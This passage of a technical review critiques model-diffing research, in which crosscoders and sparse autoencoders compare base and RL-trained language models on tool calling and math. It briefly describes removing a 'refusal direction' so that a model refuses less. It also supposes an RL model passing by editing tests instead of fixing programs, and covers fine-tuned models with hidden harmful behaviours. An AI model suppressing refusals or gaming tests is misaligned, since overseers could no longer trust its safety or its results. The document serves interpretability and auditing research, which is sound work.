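Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, describe how they trained the RL model. They used GRPO on 4,000 examples. Each prompt lists some tools and asks for an answer in a fixed template, with one pair of tags around the model's thoughts, another around its tool calls and a third around any reply to the user. The reward is

reward = format (0 or 1) + correctness (−3 to 3)

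The format part is 1 if the required tags appear in the right order. The correctness part compares the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with those in a reference answer. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calling, this training raised the 3B model's score from 33% to 53%.

Qian and colleagues started RL training from the Instruct version of Qwen2.5, which had already learned to follow instructions. Shportko and colleagues compare the released RL model with the base model. If the released model was trained with the published recipe, their diff combines the effects of instruction training and RL, and a feature found only in the RL model could come from either.

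The researchers trained 48 crosscoders on this pair, using 40,000 samples of general web text and 40,000 samples of ToolRL's prompts and answers. Twelve were ordinary crosscoders, and the other 36 were dedicated feature crosscoders, which reserve a block of features for each model. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 features, with 45, 90 or 160 active at a time, and each reserved block took up 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary. Half of the dedicated crosscoders had an extra penalty on the reserved features.

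According to the model card for one of the 48, *cc-D8k-nol1-k45* by antebe1, the activations came from layer 13 of the models' 36 layers, and only from the last token of each sample. The tool samples include repeats. If they all come from the 4,000 examples that Qian and colleagues used, each appears about ten times, and the crosscoder learned from only about 44,000 distinct samples.

### One feature or thirty-three

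To choose features for steering, the researchers ranked them by how well they separated tool text from general text:

d = (average strength on tool text − average strength on general text) / typical spread of the strengths

They kept features that fired on at least 30% of the tool samples and at most 10% of the general ones. In the dedicated crosscoder that they used for the main steering test, 7 of the 819 features reserved for the RL model qualified. They then amplified the chosen features in the RL model:

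new activation = old activation + Σᵢ (α − 1) fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction in the RL model. With α = 32, steering adds 31 times what the feature already contributes. Steering has no effect where the feature is inactive.

The main measure, tool correctness, is the percentage of answers that name one of the tools listed in the prompt. Amplifying one reserved feature raised this score by 65 points on 40 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.9 to 82.1. The ordinary crosscoder's largest gain was 70 points (53.5 to 86.5), with 33 features. The effect extended beyond layer 13, with a single feature raising the score by at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested.

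The table gives the gain in points for different numbers of features at layer 13. A dash marks a number that the researchers did not test.

| Features amplified | Dedicated crosscoder, reserved for RL model | Dedicated crosscoder, shared | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| 7 | 47.5 | 27.5 | – |
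| 33 | – | – | 70.0 |
| 38 | – | 62.5 | – |

The contrast between one feature and 33 is weaker than it sounds. The ordinary crosscoder gained 57.5 points with two features, well within the margin of error of its peak, and the researchers didn't test any number between 9 and 33. The two kinds of crosscoder did equally well on average across the 30 combinations of feature number and steering strength tested on both. With one feature, the dedicated crosscoder was ahead by 17.5 points, or seven prompts out of 40.

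Each figure in the table is also the best result from several steering strengths tried on the same 40 prompts, and selecting the best this way tends to exaggerate the gains. The researchers acknowledge that they have not repeated the best results on new prompts.

Shportko and colleagues also mapped the features by the similarity of their decoder directions. In a dedicated crosscoder, the features reserved for the RL model formed a separate region, and about 98% of their nearest neighbours came from the same block. In an ordinary crosscoder, the comparison group was the 819 features whose decoder norms were most skewed towards the RL model. Only 16% of their nearest neighbours came from the same group, little more than the 10% expected by chance. They conclude that reserving blocks changes the directions of the features' decoder vectors as well as their lengths.

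Some of this separation may come from the design. A feature reserved for one model has a direction of zero length for the other. If the map concatenated each feature's two directions, every feature reserved for the RL model would be orthogonal to every feature reserved for the base model, even if the two represented the same thing.

### Capability spillover

The reserved features did not capture everything related to tools. When the researchers replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there, the base model's tool correctness rose from zero to an average of 6.8%, with no change to its weights. They call this capability spillover and attribute it to tool-related information in the decoder directions of the shared features, which the crosscoder learned from both models together.

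The base model still never produced a call in the required template, but it scored by naming a suitable tool in ordinary prose. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the choice of tool depends partly on the shared features, while the template depends on features specific to the RL model. Spillover averaged 8.9 points in the ordinary crosscoders and 6.1 in the dedicated ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

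The result has simpler explanations. The score counts any tool on the prompt's list, so a disturbance that made the base model repeat more of its prompt would also raise it. Reconstructing the base model's activations with an SAE trained only on the base model would test for this. The signal could also have come directly from the RL model. A crosscoder normally computes its feature strengths from both models' activations, and the paper does not say what the encoder received from the RL model during this test.

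The researchers warn that publishing a crosscoder trained on a weak and a strong model could give users of the weak model some of the strong model's abilities. The risk looks small for now because the base model produced no tool call that software could run.

### Filter or sink

Shportko and colleagues suggest that a reserved block could work as either a sink or a filter. A sink would collect everything that distinguishes the RL model's tool calling and leave none of it in the shared features. A filter would collect only the most model-specific part. They regard a sink as the extreme case of a filter, possible only if the new ability has nothing in common with what the two models share.

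The researchers conclude that the block is a filter, partly from the effect of the extra penalty. Reconstruction raised tool correctness in both the RL model and the base model. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, the RL model gained an average of 34.8 points without the penalty and 25.8 with it. With 10% reserved, it gained 35.2 without the penalty and 32.0 with it. The researchers infer that the penalty pushed tool-related information into the shared features, where it helped the RL model less and was more available to the base model.

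Their full results give this only weak support. The 36 dedicated crosscoders form 18 pairs that differ only in the penalty. With the penalty, the RL model's gain was lower in 11 pairs and higher in 7, and it fell by 4.5 points on average, with a standard error of about 3. If the penalty had moved much tool information into the shared features, spillover should have grown clearly, but it rose only from 5.7 to 6.6 points.

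The steering results are better evidence for a filter. Amplifying 38 shared features raised tool correctness by 62.5 points, almost as much as amplifying the best reserved feature. That would be hard to explain if the reserved block held all the relevant information. Amplifying shared and reserved features together raised correctness by at most 35 points, and the researchers suspect that the features' directions interfere with one another.

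### Reconstruction that changes behaviour

A more serious problem is that the crosscoders changed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. The RL model's tool correctness was 19% before reconstruction and averaged 50.1% afterwards. All 48 crosscoders raised it, to between 26% and 83%. A faithful reconstruction of the model's activations would have left the score near 19%. A feature that is important in the reconstructed model may therefore matter less in the original.

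Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest features removes noise that had interfered with tool calls. They found almost no relation between a crosscoder's reconstruction error and the RL model's gain (correlation 0.08), so a low error did not guarantee that the model would behave as before. Another possibility is that the reconstructions are biased towards typical tool-calling activations, because half of the training samples came from ToolRL.

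This also makes the 65-point gain harder to interpret. Reconstruction alone brought the RL model to 57% with the crosscoder used for that result. A model at 57% can gain at most 43 points, so the steering test must have started from a lower score, which the paper does not report. If it started from the original 19%, steering reached 84%. Reconstruction alone would then account for 38 of the 65 points, and the feature would add at most 27. This is a rough estimate because the two tests used different numbers of prompts.

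### What counts as a correct call

A score of 19% is surprisingly low for a model trained to call tools, especially since a call to any tool on the list counts. The researchers limited answers to 200 tokens, and the model writes out its reasoning before calling a tool, so some answers may have reached the limit before the call.

The prompts may be another reason. In the paper's one worked example, the prompt lists seven tools for handling lists and text, apparently with no user request. Without steering, the model replied that the request was unclear and asked for details, which counted as a failure. With steering, it made up a user who wanted to split the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into chunks of two, called the splitting tool correctly, and got full marks.

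Qian and colleagues present asking for missing details, rather than calling a tool, as a strength of their training. In one example, a user wants to buy a cinema ticket without naming the film, and the RL-trained model asks which film instead of calling the booking tool. Steering a model to call a tool in such a case would raise its tool correctness but make it less useful, and possibly less safe if the call spends money or deletes a file.

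Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how readily the model calls tools under one fixed prompt. They did not look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best tool use, and they do not claim that RL gave the model an ability the base model lacked. In that respect, their result fits the view of Venhoff and colleagues that RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

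### A fixed template and a known task

Feature 136, the one behind the 65-point gain, fires on the tags of ToolRL's template and the standard text around them. The other high-ranking features described come from a second dedicated crosscoder and also mostly concern the format or the presence of tools. The researchers had a language model describe each feature and then use that description to pick out the texts on which the feature fired. Of the ten features listed, four reached their threshold of 80% accuracy, and two scored 50%, no better than guessing.

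A template is easy for a feature dictionary to capture. The same few tags occur throughout the tool samples and almost never in general text, so one feature that detects them greatly reduces the reconstruction error. Training also rewards the template directly. Deciding whether a request needs a tool, or how to recover from a failed call, involves different words and evidence each time, and these results do not show that a diff could find such a skill.

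*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a similar result for two models fine-tuned on invented documents, one set about baking and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. In each model, a single feature accounted for most of what training had changed. The narrowness of the tool task may therefore explain why one feature stood out there better than the use of RL does.

This kind of steering may not need a dictionary either. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages switched the model's call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of tool pairs, depending on the model. Random directions of the same length switched at most 3 of 210. This was a different task, since the models were already going to call a tool. But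 the same method could be applied to the RL model, using the difference between its average activations on prompts where it calls a tool and prompts where it doesn't. Comparing that with the crosscoder feature would show what the crosscoder adds. Wu and colleagues could also identify the required tool from the activations of base models that were poor at writing calls, though this may only reflect the topic of the request.

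Shportko and colleagues do not report steering with random directions. They also do not report removing feature 136 to check whether tool calls decline, although they claim in the workshop abstract that the features "causally mediate" tool calling. Steering shows that amplifying the feature can produce tool calls, but only ablation could show that the RL model depends on the feature.

The feature's place in the reserved block also does not show that RL created it. Both models receive the same tags, and the base model may represent them just as well. As a control, Fujisawa and Kondo trained 12 ordinary crosscoders on a model paired with itself, so the activations on both sides were identical, and none produced any model-specific features. A dedicated feature crosscoder would always have such features because it reserves some for each side, but training one on two copies of the base model would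 show whether a template feature appears in a reserved block even without RL.

The researchers also knew in advance that the model had learned to call tools. They used ToolRL data to train the crosscoders, rank the features and measure the effect of steering. Their ranking compares tool text with general text and does not compare the two models. An auditor without that knowledge would have had 819 reserved features to examine and no tool text to rank them by.

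## Task contexts missing from the dictionary's training data

Shportko and colleagues found their tool-calling feature using crosscoders for which half of the training samples came from tool-use data. Most published dictionaries are trained on web pages and chat logs, which contain few tool calls and hardly any long transcripts of a model carrying out a task. A diff that uses such a dictionary may therefore show no change because no feature covers the situation in which the two models differ.

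### How a dictionary comes to lack a feature

A dictionary is trained to reduce its reconstruction error on the activations it receives. If nothing in the training text leads the model to represent "the tool returned an error", that direction never appears in the activations and the dictionary doesn't learn a feature for it. When an auditor later runs the dictionary on a transcript in which a tool fails, the reconstruction uses only the features the dictionary has and omits whatever they don't capture.

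More often the context does occur, but too rarely to earn a feature. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, at a typical strength f. If its direction has length 1 and no other feature does the same job, it reduces the average squared error per token by roughly

p × f²

A feature for tool errors that is active on one token in ten million, at strength 10, reduces the average squared reconstruction error by 0.00001. A feature for commas in legal text that is active on one token in ten thousand, at strength 1, reduces it by 0.0001, which is ten times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training keeps the comma feature. In a crosscoder, the ratio rises to twenty if both models represent the commas and only the RL-trained model represents the tool errors.

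Even very large dictionaries are too small to cover every concept a model has learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the model could list all the London boroughs but an SAE with 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) quotes an estimate from the same project that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary with a billion features.

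A dictionary may also fold a rare feature into a broader one. It might learn one feature for "something went wrong" instead of separate features for "the tool returned an error" and "the user reports an error". If RL teaches the model to react specifically to tool errors, the broad feature could look much the same before and after RL. O'Neill and colleagues describe a related fault called feature absorption, in which a feature tied to particular words partly replaces a broader feature, which then fails to activate in some places where it should.

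Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found a case of this kind in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs on its middle layer, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a collection of general text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. They then tested how well each SAE could account for the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction makes the model refuse less often.

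It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to rebuild the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The closest match in the Pile SAE seemed to represent harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared. The closest match in the chat SAE fired mostly at the end of a harmful request, just before the model refused. On 100 harmful requests, removing the chat SAE's feature prevented more refusals than removing the Pile SAE's. Kissane and colleagues suggest that text about harm is common in the Pile, but harmful instructions are too rare there to be worth one of the SAE's 32,768 features. They tested only one small model, with one SAE per dataset.

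### What 100 million tokens contain

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, with half of the text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M. If a context has probability p of occurring at each token, it is expected to occur N × p times in N tokens, and the chance that it never occurs is about e^(−Np). The table counts one token per occurrence. Its last column gives the expected number for a much larger run, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

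| Frequency of the context | Expected occurrences in 100 million tokens | Chance of no occurrence in 100 million | Expected occurrences in 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 1,000 | Practically none | 400,000 |
| Once in 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 4,000 |
| Once in 100 million | 1 | 37% | 400 |
| Once in a billion | 0.1 | 90% | 40 |

A context found once in ten million tokens therefore appears about ten times in the training data. The training run went through the data roughly twice (100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs), but this only repeated the same ten examples. Ten examples are almost certainly too few. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, and if the estimate for a billion features scales down in proportion, it would reliably capture only concepts that occur at least once in about 131,000 tokens, or about 760 times in the training data.

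The training procedure can also lose rare features. It treats a feature as dead if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens, then trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. A feature for a context that appears on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being inactive that long, and training could then shift it towards something more common. In synthetic tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that crosscoders of every design they tested learned concepts specific to one model later than shared ones, so a short training run is less likely to find them.

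The same data did reveal some broad differences. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not expected. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Other features made GPT-OSS claim to be ChatGPT and made the DeepSeek model repeat Chinese government positions. All of these concern subjects that come up in ordinary chats. Both models write out long reasoning before they answer, but none of the features the researchers highlight concerns reasoning. This may be partly because they searched for features whose descriptions sounded worrying.

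Some behaviours that occur in chats also had no close match in the dictionary. The researchers compared three directions, which make Llama more sycophantic, more "evil" or more prone to invent facts, with all 131,072 features. The best matches had cosine similarities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The dictionary may have lacked features for these behaviours or spread them over several features. Combining the closest shared features still transferred the sycophantic direction to Qwen, where it had a similar effect.

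A feature may also be missing by chance, since the features a dictionary learns vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token varied more than those with an L1 penalty. The closely related BatchTopK rule may therefore also make a crosscoder's features depend more on chance. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one of their crosscoders from three random starts, a general feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but narrower ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two.

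### Text that the trained model writes

RL makes these gaps more serious because the model learns from text it writes itself, such as a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens, a series of tool calls with the software's replies, or repeated attempts to repair a program. A new ability may matter only in such text. Suppose a model learns through RL to notice failed tool calls, which occur once in every 2,000 tokens of its own transcripts but once in a billion tokens of web pages and chat logs. A dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of the transcripts would have about 50,000 examples in its training data, while the same amount of general text would probably contain none.

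Chat logs don't fill this gap. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a variety of models, not from the two being compared, and chatbot users rarely give a model the kind of task that RL trains.

The length of the training text matters too, since a model's activations at one token depend on everything before it. *Delta-Crosscoder* limits every training sequence to 1,024 tokens. The 8B model that Zhu and colleagues trained with RL wrote answers averaging 7,200 tokens, so this limit would cut off about 86% of an average answer. Splitting the answer into shorter pieces would keep all the words, but the model would process each piece without the reasoning before it, so a feature for "this contradicts an earlier step" might never become active.

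The text used to train a dictionary may matter more than which model it is trained on. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on a base model's activations on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations on the Pile. Their earlier work had found that SAEs usually transfer between a base model and its chat version when the text is the same. RL with GRPO often changes a model less than chat training does, so a dictionary from the base model might also work on an RL-trained version if it is trained on the right transcripts. Nobody has shown this for an ability that only the RL-trained model has.

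A feature that works on one kind of text may also work less well on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 SAEs and a range of datasets to look for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Probes (simple classifiers trained on labelled activations) outperformed the SAE features, so the residual stream contained more information about answerability than those features captured.

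### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* tries to recover small changes that an ordinary crosscoder ignores. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and lets the other 80% differ between the models, though each of these still has a direction in both. The shared features get twice the quota of active places per token. They can then describe the bulk of the activations, which the models have in common. On top of the usual reconstruction loss, the method adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations:

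‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

Here A is the model before fine-tuning, B is the fine-tuned model, and the sum covers only the non-shared features. A small change contributes little to the total reconstruction error, but it can make up most of the difference xᴮ − xᴬ. Because the shared features do not count towards this loss, training must use the non-shared features to account for the change.

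The method also changes the dictionary's training text. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the answers. These texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chats and, where available, the data used for fine-tuning.

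The ten test models had each learned something narrow, such as false facts, risky financial advice or hints about a secret word. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms in the fine-tuned model. The method succeeded if at least one of these features changed the learned behaviour when used for steering and was most strongly activated by texts that fitted that behaviour. The table compares the method with three other crosscoders. One reserves a block for shared features, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed, and the other two use plain BatchTopK with quotas of 200 and 400 active features.

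| What the models had learned | Number of models | *Delta-Crosscoder* | Reserved shared block | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts from invented documents | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving hints about a secret word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A preference for cats, learned from number sequences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
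| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with a quota of 200 but gives the total as four elsewhere. *Delta-Crosscoder* did clearly better by either count. The margin comes largely from the three Llama models that gave harmful advice, which are variations on one recipe and so not quite three independent successes. The researchers also counted the cat model as a success, although steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In the base model, steering produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

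A control experiment compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of them controlled any behaviour. The method therefore doesn't seem to produce false differences, at least in this simple case. Genuine changes may be only slightly more visible on this measure. In one version of the experiment, the highest reported relative norm is 52.5, presumably a percentage. The feature's direction would then be only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original, far below the cut-offs that other papers use to call a feature model-specific.

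A further test measured whether an auditor could use the features to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5.2 had to infer it from two steered replies and the texts that most strongly activated a feature. It did about as well as an existing method in which an AI agent questions the model repeatedly, except on the cat model, where the agent did better.

The ten models had learned from documents, examples of bad advice, word games and lists of numbers, and the paper does not describe any of them as trained by RL. The results show that a crosscoder can find small, narrow changes, but not whether it can find an ability learned through RL.

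The researchers left the fine-tuning data out of the dictionary's training data in two cases, one involving harmful advice and the other a false claim about a vote on abortion in Kansas. The method still found features that controlled these behaviours, which is the most encouraging result for an auditor. But narrow fine-tuning of this kind often affects how a model responds to unrelated prompts. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Kansas claim, the model mentioned the vote in reply to open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" A learned ability to recover from a failed tool call is unlikely to appear in replies to such prompts. Chen and colleagues found that on general text, the changes from GRPO were no larger than the variation between training runs.

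Answers written by both models would be more useful than web pages for comparing a base model with one that reasons at length on almost any prompt, because they would contain second thoughts and changes of approach that web pages lack. The paper's ablations varied only the fine-tuning data and dictionary size, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from such text and how much from the new loss.

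### What the reconstruction error hides

A dictionary's average error is a poor guide to whether a feature is missing. Researchers usually report explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It was 81.7% for both kinds of crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained. Suppose a missing feature is active at one token in 100,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance at those tokens. Adding it to the dictionary would raise the explained variance by 0.0001 percentage points.

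A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still lack the feature that controls a behaviour. On the three Llama models in *Delta-Crosscoder* that gave harmful advice, BatchTopK with a quota of 400 explained 81.6% of the variance but found no feature that controlled the behaviour. The paper's own method explained slightly less, between 80.1% and 80.5%, and found one in each model. In the refusal experiment, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance on chats, compared with 81% for the chat SAE. The Pile SAE lacks a usable refusal feature, but the six-point gap gives little indication of that.

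The error can also greatly affect behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Some of this error appears to consist of features that the dictionary could have learned. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with two kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 models. One was Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google trained on general text, and the other they trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activations:

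x − x̂ ≈ Bx

If the error were pure noise, no such matrix could predict it. If the SAE has missed a feature that corresponds to a straight direction, the error contains that direction whenever the feature is active, and B can predict that part of the error. The errors of Gemma Scope's general SAEs were easier to predict in this way than those of the medical SAEs, so the general SAEs had probably missed more such features. The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance at the same number of active features, but they had the advantage of being tested on the kind of text they were trained on.

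Auditors could use reconstruction error to check whether a dictionary suits the task. They would run both models on the same transcripts and compare the errors token by token. If the error were much larger for the RL-trained model just after a tool call, the dictionary would probably be missing something there. This check would not identify the missing feature, and it would miss any feature that the dictionary lacks equally for both models. It would still be better than treating an empty list of differences as evidence of no change. It would also work for a dictionary trained once and applied to every checkpoint.

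### Training on the task

Training the dictionary on text from the task often solves this problem. O'Neill and colleagues give examples of features from their medical SAEs, including ones for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear and taste. Their examples from Gemma Scope on the same kind of text include features for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical SAEs were trained on half as many tokens as Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders, so for a narrow subject, choosing the right text can make up for having less of it.

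Muhamed and colleagues show how to specialize a dictionary with only a few examples to start from. They began with an SAE trained on general web text for the small model Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a general collection, then continued training the SAE on that text. The specialized SAE had features for a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE given further training on general text.

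They also tried a loss that gives more weight to examples the SAE reconstructs badly. For a batch of N examples with losses Lᵢ, the tilted loss is

(1/t) log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ))

When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In a batch with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average gives each example a quarter of the weight. With t = 1, the example with a loss of 5 gets 95%. A rare context that the dictionary describes poorly can then influence training even if it appears only once in a batch. In these experiments, the change improved coverage of rare concepts but made the features less precise. The method does not need labels for the rare examples, but the data must include them.

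All these remedies require knowing the task in advance. O'Neill and colleagues chose medicine, Muhamed and colleagues chose physics, and Shportko and colleagues chose tool calls. An auditor looking for an unknown ability has no examples to start a search with. Even with examples, a search of web text may find little that resembles an RL-trained model's transcripts.

A specialized dictionary can also do worse on other text. The chat SAE of Kissane and colleagues explained 74% of the variance on the Pile, while the Pile SAE explained 81%. A dictionary trained only on the RL tasks could similarly miss side effects outside those tasks, such as a change in how the model treats users. Mixing task text with general text reduces this risk but leaves fewer features for each. Some features may also look relevant only because the text is new, as in the control experiment for the sleeper agents.

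The developer of a model has an advantage over an outside auditor because RL generates the necessary text during training. In the study of competition programming, the model wrote 1,024 solutions at every training step. If each were 7,000 tokens long, 14 steps would produce about 100 million tokens. Developers who save these transcripts can train a dictionary on what the model did, without guessing what it learned. Suppose a flaw in the programming tasks let the model pass by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. The saved transcripts would contain examples of this even if no one had noticed it. An auditor who wrote new programming tasks would see it only if those tasks had the same flaw.

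## One dictionary applied to every checkpoint

To follow a feature through an RL run, researchers must recognize it at each checkpoint. Separately trained SAEs don't allow this, because each has an arbitrary feature order and may learn different features.

One remedy is to match features by their behaviour. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate SAE on each pretraining checkpoint and treats two features as the same if their strengths on the same text have a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature therefore seems to disappear if its correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49, or if the next SAE happens not to learn it.

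Using a single dictionary removes the need to match features across dictionaries. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trains a small SAE on the base model alone and applies it, unchanged, to every checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning. Every feature keeps its direction, but the SAE has no feature for anything that first appears during fine-tuning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track, which trains one SAE on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints together.

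### Measuring drift

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, which the paper calls the base model. The researchers trained it on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the base model. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and appeared inside a pair of answer tags or a LaTeX box.

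The researchers recorded the residual stream at layer 27 of the model's 28 layers, at the last token of each prompt. They pooled these activations from all 13 checkpoints, put them on a common scale, and trained an SAE with 12,288 features, of which the 32 strongest are active at a time. They then froze the SAE and ran it over every checkpoint. The drift of a feature is

drift = average strength at the last checkpoint − average strength in the base model

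Positive drift means that RL amplified the feature, and negative drift means that RL suppressed it.

Because the directions are fixed, drift measures only changes in strength. Suppose RL rotated a concept's direction by 30 degrees without changing its strength. Measured along the old direction, the concept would seem to weaken to 87% of its former strength (the cosine of 30 degrees). Pooling helps because the SAE can learn the new direction as a separate feature. But if each checkpoint contributes equally, a concept that exists only at the last checkpoint appears in at most a thirteenth of the training activations, so the SAE is less likely to learn it than a concept present at every checkpoint.

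### Small changes near the output

Only about ten features changed substantially. Du and colleagues also trained SAEs at other depths, and the largest drift grew towards the output.

| Layer | 6 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drift of any feature | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.060 |

The largest drift at layer 13, near the middle of the model, was about a fifth of the largest at layer 27. Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders at the middle layer, which may be another reason they found so few differences after RL. But drift would normally grow somewhat with depth after any training. The stream at a late layer contains the changes from all earlier layers, and the late layers prepare the next token, so any change in what the model writes should be easiest to see there.

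It is unclear how small the drift was. Du and colleagues list drifts of 0.47 and 0.81 for one of the same features when they compare two GRPO runs, far above the maximum of 0.060 in the table. They may have used another scale or other token positions, but they do not explain the difference. The direction of the changes is more reliable. The most affected features moved the same way in two GRPO runs and in a run with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm. Across four algorithms, the average correlation between the drifts of all features was 0.42.

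The researchers also report that about 86% of the total amplification took place before step 50, the first checkpoint after the base model, although they describe the change as gradual. The other eleven checkpoints can show only how the remaining 14% developed.

Du and colleagues interpreted each feature by looking at the tokens on which it fired most strongly while the model wrote its answers. The amplified features fired on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX blocks, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. The suppressed ones fired on the objects and units in the problem and on connecting text. Du and colleagues conclude that RL mostly strengthened formatting. That is debatable for arithmetic operators, since a model that writes more of them may be doing more of its calculation in writing.

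Selecting features whose average strength followed the training reward across checkpoints produced a similar list. This adds less support than it seems to, because over 13 checkpoints any two quantities that both mostly rise will be strongly correlated, whether or not they are connected.

### Steering towards the rewarded format

Du and colleagues scored every answer in three ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the required tags or box, as the reward did. Lenient accuracy ignores the format and counts any correct final answer. The tag rate is the share of answers that use the required format, right or wrong. They then steered the base model by adding the directions of the amplified features, multiplied by a dose α, to the residual stream at layer 27. The table gives percentages.

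| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Steered, α = 5 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At the best dose, steering matched the RL-trained model on all three measures. The published margins of error correspond to a test of 120 problems. Under strict scoring, the base model solved 6, the steered model 23 and the RL-trained model 21. Under lenient scoring, they solved 33, 40 and 37, differences that could easily be chance. Most of the gain from this short RL run therefore came from presenting answers in a form that earned the reward. In one example, the base model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tags. The RL-trained model did essentially the same arithmetic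 and included the tags.

According to the abstract, steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's performance gain, but the paper never derives this figure. In the table, steering raised strict accuracy by 14.2 points and RL raised it by 12.5, which is a recovery of 114%.

Steering at layer 27 is also a limited test of what the features do, because at most one layer follows and adding a direction there does little more than make certain tokens more likely. Random directions did not have the same effect, which shows that the choice of tokens matters. A useful comparison would be to raise the probability of the answer tags directly, without a dictionary.

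Longer RL training had a larger effect. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model on the same test, and 98% of answers had the required format. The steering experiment does not cover this later gain.

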